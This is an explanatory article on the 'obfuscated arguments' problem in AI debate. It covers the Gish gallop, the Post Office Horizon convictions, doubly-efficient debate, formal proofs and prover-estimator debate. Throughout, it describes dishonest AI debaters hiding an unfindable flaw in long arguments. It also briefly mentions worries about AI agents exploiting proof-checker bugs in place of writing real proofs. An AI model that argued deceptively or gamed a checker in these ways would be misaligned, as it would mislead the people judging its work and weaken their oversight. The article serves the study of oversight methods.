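In public debate, a speaker can overwhelm an opponent with many weak claims in quick succession. The anthropologist Eugenie Scott named this the "Gish gallop" in 1994, after the creationist Duane Gish. It works because a false claim usually takes much longer to refute than to make. If each claim takes ten seconds to make and a minute to answer, a speaker can make 30 claims in five minutes, and the opponent would need half an hour to answer them.

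Unlike the mathematicians' errors, a Gish gallop is often a deliberate tactic, but its flaws are easy to find. If 20 of the 30 claims are false, a judge who picks three at random and checks them properly has about a 97% chance of finding at least one false claim. If an argument has one false leaf among 1,024, three random checks would find it about 0.3% of the time. The opponent of a Gish gallop also knows what is wrong with each claim and only lacks the time to explain it, which is close to the stalling that Kovařík and Carey studied.

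More time, a written exchange or a limit on the number of claims therefore helps a lot. The 2019 rules for the physics debates already limited the number of claims, and recursion lets the honest debater focus on the weakest claim.

American school debaters developed a similar tactic, called "spreading", in which they speak extremely fast and hope the other side will leave some arguments unanswered. It works because judges often treat an unanswered argument as conceded. Public forum debate, a format American schools adopted in the early 2000s, is meant for lay judges, who could not follow such speeches.

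### The Post Office's computer records

For years, British courts accepted incorrect financial records that defendants could not refute. In 1999, the Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system run by Fujitsu, in its branches. When Horizon showed money missing, the Post Office held the subpostmaster in charge of the branch responsible. Many subpostmasters knew they had taken nothing and that the figures must be wrong. But they could not say where the error was, because they had no access to the code or to most of the records. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases connected with the system.

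The rules of evidence made it harder for subpostmasters to defend themselves. The Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on a computer record to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement in 1999. Courts then presumed that a computer was working unless there was evidence to the contrary, so a subpostmaster who suspected a fault needed some evidence of it. The rules of the physics debates put a similar burden on the opponent of an argument.

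In this case, however, other people could find the errors. Fujitsu kept a log of known faults. When 555 claimants sued the Post Office, they obtained internal documents and expert analysis. In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could have caused shortfalls in branch accounts. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, holding that the Post Office had failed to investigate and disclose problems with Horizon and had in effect tried to make defendants prove that no money was missing. Parliament quashed hundreds more convictions by statute in 2024, and in January 2025 the government asked for evidence on whether to change the presumption about computers.

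Nobody had planted the bugs, but the Post Office withheld information that would have helped defendants find them. Disclosure is a good remedy for this kind of concealment. American federal courts also use disclosure when there are too many records to examine conveniently in court. Rule 1006 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets a party summarise such records if the other side can inspect the originals.

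Disclosure would help much less against an obfuscated argument. The dishonest debater doesn't know where the flaw is either, so they have no log of known faults to hand over. They could disclose the whole argument, but that would help only if someone could search it for the flaw.

### Refusing what nobody can check

Mathematicians and courts have often declined to rely on arguments they could not check. Most number theorists treated the conjecture as unproven and waited for Mochizuki to fill the gap in his papers, without refuting them line by line. Similarly, the 1984 rule on computer records let a court exclude a record without finding any error in it.

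Refusing to accept an argument that no one can check protects people from false conclusions, but it also delays or excludes true ones. In the terms used for debate, it increases soundness at the expense of some completeness. Hales's proof was correct when the referees gave up on it. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing the 1984 rule partly because it could keep out reliable evidence, and Parliament later repealed it.

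The loss grows as more arguments arrive than people can read. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), about 45% came with code for Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. Three of the papers without Lean code have since been retracted because of a sign error. A journal that refused every paper its referees could not check thoroughly would turn away many correct papers along with those three.

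None of these cases involves anyone deliberately building an argument with a flaw that nobody could find. The hidden bad mortgages that Arora and colleagues described come closest, but they are a theoretical construction, not a documented fraud. Historians would also have trouble recognising a successful case. If nobody doubted the conclusion, the argument would simply look correct. If somebody knew it was false, the record would show two experts disagreeing and neither able to point to the mistake, as it did for 15 years after Simpson's paper. The lack of documented cases is therefore only weak evidence that people have never used such arguments.

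## Does shifting the burden of proof, or another simple remedy, solve it?

When an argument is too long to check and nobody can point to a flaw in it, the winner depends on who has the burden of proof. In the physics debates, the critic had the burden, because the judge had to accept an argument unless the critic showed where it failed. Mathematicians instead put the burden on Mochizuki and waited for him to fill the gap in his papers. Neither rule separates obfuscated arguments from honest ones, and the other simple remedies proposed since 2020 work only in some cases.

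### Who has to point to the flaw?

Suppose one debater defends a claim with a 1,000-step argument, and the other says it must contain a mistake but can't find one. If the critic has to find the mistake, the defender wins, whether the argument is sound or obfuscated. If the defender has to remove all doubt, the critic wins in both cases. When each side gives a long argument for its own answer, either rule leads to a draw, which Barnes considered as damaging as a win for the dishonest side.

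Requiring the defender to remove all doubt especially disadvantages long honest arguments. Suppose all 1,000 steps are correct and the judge is 99.9% sure of each. If the judge treats the steps as independent, their confidence in the whole argument is 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 37%. For that confidence to reach 95%, the argument could have at most 51 steps.

The judge also has no easy way to tell whether the steps are independent. If they all rely on one principle, they may be right or wrong together, in which case the whole argument is 99.9% certain. But if they are the 1,000 claims of a factoring argument, one of them must be false, and the chance that all are true is zero. Estimates of 99.9% for each of 1,000 steps are therefore compatible with any confidence in the whole argument from 0% to 99.9%.

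Putting the burden of proof on the defender makes sense when refusing does little harm. If an AI system proposes an optional change to a program, the developer can do without it. Deciding whether to close a bridge has no such safe default, because closing a sound bridge is harmful and leaving a dangerous one open is worse. The judge could go with whichever answer seemed likelier before the debate, but then the debate would contribute nothing.

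### Spot checks and cross-examination

Random checks work well if an argument fails only when many of its steps are wrong. If at least 5% of the steps must be wrong to overturn the conclusion, 59 checks have a 95% chance of finding a wrong step in an argument that fails. But random checks rarely find a single fatal flaw in a large argument, and Li and colleagues proved that choosing the checks more cleverly would not solve this.

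A developer could compensate for the low chance of detection with heavy penalties, as tax authorities do with audits. If a judge checks 100 of 1,000 steps, they will find a single flaw 10% of the time, so a penalty of more than nine times the reward would give the obfuscated argument a negative expected reward. This could work if judges almost never made mistakes.

This remedy fails for larger arguments, where 100 checks would almost never find the flaw, so the penalty would have to be enormous. If judges wrongly reject even one correct step in 1,000, they would reject about 9.5% of sound arguments over the same 100 checks. Any penalty large enough to deter obfuscated arguments would then deter honest ones too.

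Cross-examination exposes a debater who changes the meaning of a term, but it doesn't show the honest debater where a flaw is. In the factoring example, a copy of the dishonest debater can say of each interval that it contains no factor. These answers are clear and consistent, but the honest debater still can't tell which one is false.

*Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* (2026), by a former competitive debater, recommends borrowing rules from American policy debate. Each team presents its arguments in opening speeches, faces cross-examination, and may not add new arguments in its rebuttals. The team defending the proposition has the burden of proof but also gets the last speech.

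These rules are meant to stop critics from saving their best objection for the last turn, which AI critics had learned to do in an experiment at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Obfuscated arguments are a different problem, because the critic has no such objection to save. A ban on late arguments could make matters worse, because a critic who is still searching may find the flaw only after the deadline. The author said they came across Barnes's posts on debate only after writing the proposal.

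Other former debaters replied that competitive debate is more useful as a source of warnings than of rules. One of them, David Africa, pointed out that debaters misuse phrases such as "structural reasons" because judges reward it. Another wrote that competitive pressure had changed policy debate so much that laypeople could hardly recognise it. AI training would create at least as much pressure to evade any rule when evading it benefits a debater.

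### Banning suspicious arguments, or debating them

Barnes suggested to Filan that monitors could watch debates for anything suspicious and developers could ban certain kinds of argument, such as political appeals. These measures mainly address manipulation. A ban could also exclude the factoring argument, but not the dishonest arguments about streetcars and icebergs, which had no obvious distinguishing feature.

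A ban broad enough to exclude obfuscated arguments would also exclude many honest ones, and a narrower ban would reward debaters for finding an obfuscated argument it didn't cover.

Developers could instead allow only arguments whose flaws, if any, debaters can reliably find. Barnes and Christiano saw this as one of two ways forward, and later work on debate protocols has tried to identify such arguments.

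Letting the debaters argue about whether an argument is suspicious would be more flexible than a fixed ban. It would work when the honest debater can explain why the opponent's argument is suspicious. For example, the honest debater can point out that the opponent's case depends on intervals too large to search, and the judge can confirm this without knowing where the factor is.

It is much less useful when the suspicion comes from experience, such as a physicist's preference for reasoning about energy instead of forces. In the example Barnes gave Filan, the opponent replies that they have also tried many problems and that forces worked better.

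In principle, the two debaters could argue over their records. One would state how often the energy method had succeeded in each half of the problems, and the other would dispute one of these figures. They could then keep halving the disputed set until they reached a single problem that the judge could check.

But people don't remember their results in such detail, and Barnes expected that an efficient AI model wouldn't either. It would keep the rule of thumb and discard its record on each training example. If a dishonest debater gave false success rates, the honest one might be sure that the overall figure was wrong but not know which half to dispute, so the debate about the suspicious argument would itself contain an obfuscated argument.

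The dishonest debater can also call an honest argument suspicious. The honest debater might then have to defend their choice of method by appealing to experience that the judge doesn't share.

### Would a flaw have come to light?

An honest debater could also argue that if their argument had a flaw, the opponent would have found it. Suppose the judge initially thinks there is a 50% chance of a flaw, and the opponent finds none. If the opponent would find an existing flaw 95% of the time, the chance falls to about 5%. If the opponent would find it only 1% of the time, the chance falls only to 49.7%.

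This reasoning favours the honest side in the factoring example, where the honest proof is short. In harder cases, the judge needs evidence of how easy a flaw would be to find. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* proposes that the critic get this evidence by testing the opponent on a similar problem whose answer only the critic knows.

Suppose the dishonest debater claims that no interval contains a factor of a large number. The critic picks two large primes, multiplies them, and gives the product to a copy of the dishonest debater that hasn't seen the debate. If the copy makes the same claim about the product, the critic knows which interval contains a factor, continues the debate on that interval, and wins.

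The test requires a problem that has a planted answer and that the opponent can't tell apart from the problems in the debate. This is easy for some problems. For example, if the task is to find an input that a cryptographic hash function maps to a particular output, the critic can choose the input first and then calculate the output.

The critic cannot feasibly plant an answer in a proof-of-work puzzle, in which the solver receives one string and must find a second so that the hash of the two together meets a fixed target. The critic would have to find a pair of strings that meets the target, which is itself too hard. The other examples of planted answers in *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* are also mathematical puzzles. For the iceberg question, the critic would have to write a physics argument that had a known flaw but looked just like the opponent's argument.

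A reader also asked why the copy couldn't just answer "I don't know". Someone replied on the researchers' behalf that this answer would count against the dishonest debater only if the judge knew the test problem was about as hard as the original. The researchers did not know how to state that condition in a useful form, so they could not make the protocol work.

### Checking what a model has learned

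None of these remedies helps much when an expert is right but relies on experience they can't convey to the judge. Barnes and Christiano's other suggestion was to find a way to trust what a model has learned from data without justifying it again in every debate. In 2020, Christiano proposed a method for this called learning the prior, which Barnes explained under a new name in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* (2021).

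Her example is a model that learns to recognise dog breeds from labelled photographs. All the huskies in these photographs are standing on snow, but some in the new photographs are standing on grass. A neural network might learn that a husky is a picture with many white pixels at the bottom. This rule fits the labelled photographs as well as "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf", but it fails when the husky is on grass. People who had never heard of huskies would still find the second rule much more plausible.

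Imitative generalisation uses that human sense of what is plausible. Instead of training a network directly on the labels, it searches for a set of written instructions, *z*, with the highest score on

log P(*z*) + Σ log P(*y* | *x*, *z*).

The first term measures how plausible people find the instructions before seeing the data. The second measures how likely people using the instructions think the correct label *y* is for each photograph *x*, added up over all the labelled photographs. The snow rule and the wolf rule fit the photographs equally well, so their scores differ only in the first term. If people find the wolf rule 100 times more plausible, its score is higher by ln 100, or about 4.6.

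People can't rate every possible set of instructions, so models learn to imitate human ratings. Once the search finds the best instructions, people use them to label a sample of the new photographs. A final model learns from this sample and labels the rest. Each model only has to imitate people on the kind of material it was trained on. The riskier step from snow to grass depends on human judgment about the instructions.

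In the physics example, the instructions might include a rule that energy is a more reliable guide than forces for a certain type of question. The search would test this rule once against all the past problems. A debater could then cite the rule instead of asking the judge to trust their experience. Barnes described this to Filan as a way for debates to end in either a checkable step of reasoning or something learned from the data.

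The main difficulty is choosing a form for *z*. It has to hold everything a neural network could learn, be practical to search for, and still make sense to people. A text containing everything a vision model has learned would be extremely long, and it's unclear how written instructions could convey what a model has learned about protein folding. Another option is a neural network with notes explaining what each part detects. But labeling the snow detector a husky detector wouldn't change the network's results on the original photographs, so people would have to notice that the note didn't fit the network's structure.

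The instructions might also just be to copy the answers of a large neural network. They would fit the data perfectly but leave people still relying on that unexplained network. People would have to rate such instructions as implausible enough that the search selects ones they can understand instead.

Rating a large *z* could bring back the original problem. *Notes on Learning the Prior* (2022) points out that a person may need only a small part of *z* to make one prediction, but has to evaluate all of it to judge its plausibility. If *z* is the size of a library, people would need debate or task decomposition to evaluate it, and a bad assumption in *z* could then be as hard to find as the flawed step in an obfuscated argument.

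Barnes called imitative generalisation "more of a research proposal than an algorithm" and told Filan that she and Christiano had no version that seemed likely to work. Christiano first imagined *z* as something much larger than a neural network, with another model summarising *z* for people. He later thought it would have to resemble the network's own structure, and in 2022 Irving thought it would probably end up being the network's weights. *Notes on Learning the Prior* suggests that in that case the proposal may reduce to interpretability, which means understanding what a trained network has learned by examining its inner workings. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) still lists imitative generalisation as one possible approach when a model's conclusions have no short justification.

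## What can be checked if the whole argument is written out?

A debate follows only one path through an argument, so a dishonest debater with an obfuscated argument never has to write all of it down. Doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2023, removes this advantage by requiring the debater defending an answer to write out every step, down to steps that a person could check, and letting the opponent read them all. It is called doubly efficient because both the honest debater and the judge must be able to do their work efficiently.

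### One debater writes, the other points

Both debaters start with a question and a procedure for answering it, such as the instructions for the caffeine review. The debate has three stages:

1. The writer carries out the whole procedure and records the result of every step, predicting what people would say wherever it calls for human judgment.
2. The critic names one step as wrong.
3. The judge reads that step and the earlier results it uses, and ignores the rest. If the step calls for human judgment, a person answers that one question. The critic wins if the step is wrong, and the writer wins if it is right.

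If the writer's answer is false, at least one step must be wrong. An honest critic can find it by carrying out the procedure and comparing the results with the writer's. If the writer has been honest throughout, any step the critic names will pass the check.

For a procedure of *T* steps, an honest debater on either side needs time at most proportional to *T* log *T*, which is roughly the work of carrying out the procedure once. The number of human answers stays the same however long the procedure is, so a person could supervise the drafting of a very long contract by judging one disputed passage. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that the honest side wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

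People answer these questions only during training. Afterwards the two models still debate, but the developer trusts the writer's answer unless the critic points out a flaw.

The writer can propose its own plan for finding out whether caffeine helps students, along with a justification that people could check step by step, so the procedure does not have to be known in advance. The theorem then accounts for the work of checking the plan, but not of coming up with it.

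### What the rule excludes

An obfuscated argument fails under these rules because the critic no longer has to guess which step is false. If one of a tree's 1,024 leaves is false, the critic reads all of them and compares each with the answer a person would give.

In the factoring example, the dishonest debater would have to write out a test of every number in the range, which is impossible. The honest debater's primality test is short enough to write out.

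But the rule also excludes honest arguments that are too long to write out. Li and colleagues point out that the debaters' work still grows with the number of leaves in the tree, which they call "infeasible in most cases". A tree with ten branches at each of 12 levels has a trillion leaves, even though a person checks only one. This kind of debate can't be used to defend a model's quick judgment if justifying that judgment would take a training set's worth of text.

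Doubly-efficient debate therefore saves human time, but people can still trust only arguments that the debaters could check in full, which is the limit Barnes and Christiano described. Brown-Cohen and colleagues later designed prover-estimator debate, a recursive protocol, to avoid writing out the whole argument.

The critic must also be able to predict human answers accurately, and those answers must be right. If people systematically misjudge some type of question, a dishonest writer can build an argument on those mistakes. In their conference slides, Brown-Cohen and colleagues listed both this problem and obfuscated arguments as future work.

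### When people disagree about a step

People often answer the same question differently. For example, 75% of reviewers might say that a study has a clear methodological flaw. In the version of the protocol that handles uncertain judgments, the writer states such a probability for every step, and the debaters then draw the answer at random.

To generate a random number, each debater names a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two numbers and keep only the part after the decimal point. If they name 0.72 and 0.55, the result is 0.27, which is below 0.75, so the debate continues as if a reviewer had said yes. The result is random as long as at least one debater chose at random. This addresses Irving and colleagues' concern that a dishonest debater could pick convenient outcomes.

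The critic can stop the debate at any step where the stated probability looks wrong. The judge then asks many people the question at that step. If the share who say yes is close enough to the stated probability, the writer wins.

A dishonest writer could still shift every probability by an amount too small for the judge to detect. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the procedure to be *K*-Lipschitz, which means that changing the probabilities of the human answers by at most *δ* changes the probability of the final result by at most *Kδ*.

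Suppose a procedure collects 1,000 yes-or-no answers, each with a 0.1% chance of being wrong. On average, these errors change the share of yes answers by at most 0.1 percentage points. But if the procedure computes whether the number of yes answers is odd, it will be wrong about 43% of the time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider a result that fragile almost meaningless.

The theorem gives these costs, where *l* is the length of a question to the oracle:

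| | Definite answers | Uncertain answers |
|---|---|---|
| Honest debater's time | O(*T* log *T*) | O(*K*²*T* log *T*) |
| Judge's time | O(*l* log *T*) | O(*K*² + *l* log *T*) |
| Human answers | O(1) | O(*K*²) |

When answers are uncertain, the honest side is guaranteed to win only 60% of the time, but repeating the debate and taking the majority result raises this guaranteed rate.

The *K*² appears because estimating a share to within 1/*K* takes about *K*² answers. The protocol saves human effort only if *K* is well below the square root of *T*, which is 32 for a procedure of 1,024 steps. A long argument that fails if any step fails does not meet this condition. If people's confidence in each of 1,000 steps falls from 100% to 99.9%, the probability that every step passes falls from 100% to 37%. *K* is then at least 632, and settling one objection would take far more human answers than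 checking every step.

Even in the easiest cases, the published proof is far from practical. With the proof's constants and *K* = 1, the judge would need about 20 million human answers to settle a single objection. A more careful analysis might reduce this number considerably.

### How little the judge has to read

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues count how many bits of the question and the debate the judge has to read. They treat a procedure as a circuit, a network of simple logic gates. The writer states the output of every gate, and the critic names a faulty one.

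If the circuit has 2<sup>20</sup> gates, or about a million, the judge reads 20 bits to identify the critic's chosen gate and three more for that gate's stated output and two inputs. In general, for a circuit with N gates, the judge reads log<sub>2</sub>&nbsp;N + 3 bits.

If judging a debate requires a long calculation, the writer can write out the calculation too, and the critic can point to a mistake in it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues used this method to extend their result to every problem that debate can efficiently decide.

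They also proved that the judge can't do much better. A judge who reads *k* bits, choosing each in light of the earlier ones, can reach fewer than 2<sup>*k*</sup> different places across all possible debates. If the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit question, the judge must be able to reach all of them, and so must read about 20 bits. Choosing places at random and accepting a one-in-three chance of error would reduce that number by at most three.

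Proving that a problem in P needs even log<sub>2</sub> *n* + 6 bits would be a breakthrough in complexity theory. It would mean that the problem needs a circuit of at least 8*n* gates, whereas the best known lower bound for any explicit problem is about 5*n*.

These results concern how much the judge has to read. They do not solve the obfuscated arguments problem, because they assume debaters with unlimited computation. A critic with limited computation can find the faulty gate if the circuit is small enough to recompute, but the hardest problems the theorem covers need circuits too large for that. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also leave open how the count changes when some steps need human judgment.

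### One prover instead of two debaters

Both forms of doubly-efficient debate need an honest critic. *How to Avoid Debate* describes two situations in which a single untrusted model, called the prover, can convince a checker without one.

In one of them, the computation is robust, meaning its result stays the same even if a small share *ε* of the human answers is wrong. The prover runs the computation, lists every question and answer, and sends the checker a short cryptographic fingerprint of the list. The prover can't feasibly change an entry later without the checker noticing. The prover then gives a short cryptographic proof that these answers lead to the claimed result. The checker picks 2/*ε* entries at random and asks people those questions.

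If *ε* is 5%, the checker asks 40 questions, even if the list has a million entries. The result is still correct if up to 5% of the answers are wrong. If more are wrong, the chance that 40 checks miss all of them is at most 13%, and three rounds reduce it to about 0.2%. Another version works even against a prover with unlimited computing power, but it needs more human answers when later questions depend on earlier ones.

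The robustness condition excludes any argument that a single flaw can ruin, whether obfuscated or honest. *How to Avoid Debate* suggests making tasks robust by rephrasing questions or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This helps with accidental errors, but not much with a prover who chooses which answers to falsify. If a conclusion depends on 1,000 steps, one false answer (0.1% of the total) can overturn it. If three people answer each question, two false answers out of 3,000 (about 0.07%) can overturn it.

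In the other situation, the oracle's answers follow a polynomial of low degree. Two different polynomials of degree *D* agree at no more than *D* points, just as two different straight lines cross at most once. The prover commits to one polynomial that encodes all the questions and another that encodes all the answers. The checker picks a random point and compares the prover's answer there with the oracle's. If any answer on the list is false, the prover's polynomial differs from the true one, so the two will almost certainly disagree at that point. With a degree of a million and 2<sup>128</sup> possible points, the chance of missing the difference is about 3 in 10<sup>33</sup>. The checker needs only one answer from the oracle, and the computation doesn't have to be robust.

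Human judgment doesn't fit this condition well. A random point usually doesn't correspond to a question a person can read, which is also why Shamir's method fails with human judges. The condition suits databases better, since a computer can turn their entries into a polynomial. But the value at a random point generally depends on every entry, so someone trustworthy must first process the whole database.

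In both situations, the prover still has to carry out the whole computation, so arguments too long to write out still can't be checked. The checker also has to know which procedure the prover should follow. *How to Avoid Debate* leaves open what to do about tasks that people can't describe as a procedure.

### Proofs that a computer can check

A formal proof, such as the one Hales's project produced, includes every step of the argument. A program checks all the steps, so nobody needs to sample them or rely on an honest critic.

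On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. He had produced it with Claude as 17 million lines of Lean code. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), there was no readable paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, which is more than any panel of referees could have checked.

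The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed that the code compiles and proves the intended statement, that experts had vetted this statement, and that several independent programs accept the proof. Sutherland reported in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 modules compiled without errors and that one of the checking programs accepted the full proof in about 28 minutes. On the day of Alpöge's release, another mathematician's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis appeared in ordinary prose. Torres reports that readers using AI models found problems in it within hours.

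A dishonest prover can't hide a false step among 17 million lines of proof if a program checks every line. A flaw could then be only in the formal statement or the checking program. People still have to judge whether the statement means what they think it means, but the statement is far shorter than the proof.

Lean relies on a small program, the kernel, to check every proof. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a spike in 2026 of bugs found in the kernel and other checkers, as AI models became good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of writing a real proof. Breitner had not seen an agent try this unless someone told it to. Developers responded by writing more independent checkers, and there are now 36. One of them, Breitner's con-leche, comes with a formal proof that it is correct.

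Formal proofs used to take people years to write, but AI models can now write the code. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in early September "hardly caused a stir".

The main limit now is which questions people can state formally. Lean FRO, the nonprofit that develops Lean, works on mathematics and on verifying software and hardware. In these fields people can often say exactly what a correct result is, although a program can meet its specification and still not do what its users wanted.

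Most other questions depend on premises that no program can check. In the iceberg puzzle, a computer could verify that the water level follows from the laws of buoyancy and a list of assumptions. People would still have to decide whether the assumptions are right, including whether to count the weight of the trapped air. A computer could also check a bridge's design calculations, but not whether the steel is as strong as they assume.

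For some tasks, people can't list all the requirements. Li and colleagues give the example of an AI agent doing social science research. It shouldn't calculate hundreds of statistics for different groups and then analyse only the most surprising one, but its instructions may not say so.

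## How does prover-estimator debate handle flaws that neither side can find?

Most arguments about contracts, bridges or social science can't be turned into formal proofs, and many are too long to write out in full. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed prover-estimator debate for such cases in 2025. It follows a single path through the argument, as the physics debates did, but the critic only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true, not find the flaw.

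*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) gives the example of a programmer who puts all the code for a task into one giant function. A reviewer can be fairly sure that the function has bugs without being able to point to one, and the programmer probably doesn't know where they are either. The reviewer would have to guess under the older rules of debate, and would usually lose. Prover-estimator debate lets the reviewer state that uncertainty without penalty.

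### The rounds and the rewards

The prover, Alice, says whether the main claim is true. The estimator, Bob, gives a probability that it is true. Each round then has four steps:

1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into *q* subclaims.
2. Bob gives a joint probability distribution over the subclaims, which means a probability for every possible combination of true and false. Two subclaims have four combinations, and ten have 1,024.
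3. A simple program works out how likely the current claim would be if Bob's new figures were right, and compares the result with his earlier figure. If the two differ in the direction Alice named, she gains the difference. If they differ in the other direction, she loses it.
4. Alice picks one subclaim. It becomes the current claim, and Bob's probability for it carries over to the next round.

Suppose Bob gave a claim a 30% chance of being true, but his probabilities for its subclaims imply 50%. Alice gains 0.2 from Bob if she said 30% was too low, and loses 0.2 to him if she said it was too high.

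After *d* splits, a human judges the last subclaim, and Alice gains or loses the difference between Bob's probability and the verdict. A copy of Alice that has not seen the debate supplies the evidence for this subclaim, so, as with cross-examination, Alice can't adapt the evidence to the path the debate took.

The rewards also grow as the debate goes on. The human's verdict has a weight of 1, the comparison before it a weight of 1/*ρ*, the one before that 1/*ρ*<sup>2</sup>, and so on, where *ρ* is a number the developer sets in advance. Before the first round, Alice receives an opening reward of 1/*ρ*<sup>*d*+1</sup> multiplied by the probability Bob assigns to her answer. With *ρ* = 4 and two splits (*d* = 2), the weights are 1/64 for the opening reward, 1/16 and 1/4 for the two comparisons, and 1 for the verdict.

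### Ten subclaims, one of them false

Suppose Alice uses the factoring argument with ten intervals. Bob knows from a primality test that the number isn't prime, so he gives her main claim a probability of 0. But neither of them can tell which interval contains a factor.

Bob gives a probability of 1/10 to each of the ten combinations in which exactly one subclaim is false. These probabilities imply that the main claim is certainly false, which is what he said before, so Alice gains nothing from the comparison. Bob needs the joint distribution to stay consistent. If he had said that each subclaim had an independent 90% chance of being true, he would have implied a 35% chance (0.9<sup>10</sup>) that all ten were true, and Alice could have exploited the inconsistency.

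Alice now picks an interval. It probably won't contain a factor, so Bob's 90% is too low by 0.1 and she can gain at most about 0.1 before weighting. But one time in ten she will pick the interval with the factor, and she will lose 0.9 by saying "too low". Her average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

If she first splits the chosen interval into ten smaller ones, Bob gives each a 1% chance of containing the factor. Her largest gain from saying "too low" falls to about 0.01, and one time in a hundred she loses 0.99. Further splits make the possible gain smaller, and her average gain stays at zero. The weights change the size of the gains and losses but not this average.

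Alice also gets no opening reward, because Bob gave her answer a probability of 0. She would have earned it by admitting that the number is not prime.

The result would be different if Alice secretly knew where the factor was. She could pick that interval, say Bob's 90% was too high, and gain 0.9. She would gain this even though she was exposing her own argument, because the rewards depend on the errors in Bob's figures. When a reader raised this case in the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Irving replied that the protocol assumes Bob knows what Alice knows. This is plausible if both are copies of one model and Bob can see Alice's reasoning. Irving said the assumption would not hold if Alice were a stronger or very different model.

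### What the main theorem guarantees

The first half of the theorem is about completeness. If Alice is honest and her argument meets two conditions, called stability and provability, her average reward is at least 1/*ρ*<sup>*d*+1</sup>. Bob can't reduce it by lying, however much computation he has.

The second half is about soundness. For every strategy Alice might use, there is a strategy for Bob that limits her average reward to

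P(Alice is right)/*ρ*<sup>*d*+1</sup> + *η*.

P(Alice is right) is the share of questions Alice answers correctly, and *η* is a small margin. If she is right 80% of the time, she can therefore earn at most 80% of the honest reward, plus *η*.

To do this, Bob needs a circuit whose size is at most of the order of

*q* · 2<sup>3*q*</sup> · *n* · *d*<sup>2</sup>/*η*<sup>2</sup>,

where *n* is the length of the question in bits, *q* is the number of subclaims in each split and *d* is the number of splits. Each gate in the circuit may run Alice's strategy, so the formula measures Bob's work relative to hers.

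The formula grows slowly with the length of the question but extremely fast with the number of subclaims. With *q* = 10, the factor 2<sup>3*q*</sup> is about a billion, so the theorem is useful only when each split produces a few subclaims. The margin *η* also has to be smaller than 1/*ρ*<sup>*d*+1</sup>, or it would outweigh the reward for honesty. With *ρ* = 4 and five splits, that reward is 1/4,096, and dividing by *η*<sup>2</sup> multiplies the size by at least 16 million.

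A tree with five levels of splits and ten subclaims per split has only 100,000 leaves, so checking all of them would take far less computation than building a Bob of that size. The protocol has an advantage when trees are much deeper. Even then, the formula grows more slowly than the tree only if *ρ* is below the square root of *q*. But the formula is only an upper limit from one method of proof, and a much smaller Bob is sometimes enough. In the example of the ten intervals, his whole strategy is to divide the probability equally.

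Training also takes many debates. If a critic chose subclaims at random, training would need about *q*<sup>*d*</sup> debates to find one flawed leaf, or 100,000 in this tree. Under the new rules, training needs on the order of *ρ*<sup>*d*</sup> debates before the difference between honest and dishonest arguments noticeably affects the rewards. With *ρ* = 4 and five splits, that is about 1,000.

### Probabilities that pass every test

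The hard part of the proof is showing that Bob always has good enough probabilities, even when nobody can answer the subclaims. The proof uses outcome indistinguishability, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2021. Bob's probabilities are indistinguishable from the truth if every test available to Alice gives nearly the same average result on the correct answers as on answers drawn at random from Bob's distribution. A test is a short program that may run Alice's own strategies.

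The proof builds such figures step by step. For ten subclaims, it starts by giving each of the 1,024 combinations of true and false the same probability. In the intervals example, a simple test distinguishes this distribution from the correct answers by counting the false subclaims. The correct answers always contain exactly one false subclaim, while answers drawn from Bob's distribution contain exactly one only about 1% of the time.

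The procedure therefore keeps moving probability towards the ten combinations with one false subclaim until the test no longer works. After that, a test could succeed only by identifying the false subclaim. If none of Alice's programs can do that, the procedure stops, and Bob is left with a probability of 1/10 for each interval.

The method, online gradient descent, adjusts the figures in small steps, each of which reduces the error exposed by the latest successful test. If a test counts as successful when its average results differ by at least *δ*, a standard result limits the number of steps to at most 9 · 2<sup>*q*</sup>/*δ*<sup>2</sup>. For ten subclaims and *δ* = 0.1, that is about 920,000. Each step adds a small piece to Bob's circuit, so the limit on steps also limits the size of the circuit.

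Alice could calculate her reward in each round from Bob's figures and a set of answers, so the reward is itself one of the tests. Her average reward must then be nearly the same as if the correct answers had replaced the ones drawn from Bob's distribution. With the correct answers, she could gain only from errors in Bob's earlier figure, which passed the same tests one round before. Her average gain per round is therefore at most 2*δ*, apart from the opening reward. The margin *η* is the sum of these gains.

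Nobody can run this procedure, because every step compares Bob's figures with the correct answers, and computing those answers for hard subclaims takes an exponential amount of computation. The proof shows that a small Bob exists but not how to find one. Developers would have to hope that ordinary training will find one. When Guan and Hou tried to train language models this way in *When Debate Fails*, the models settled on degenerate strategies.

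Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest ways to get probabilities from a language model in practice. Bob could read Alice's argument and answer at each step whether the claim seems true. Developers could then use the probability the model assigns to the word "true", or ask several times and count how often it answers "true".

### Why honest arguments must be stable

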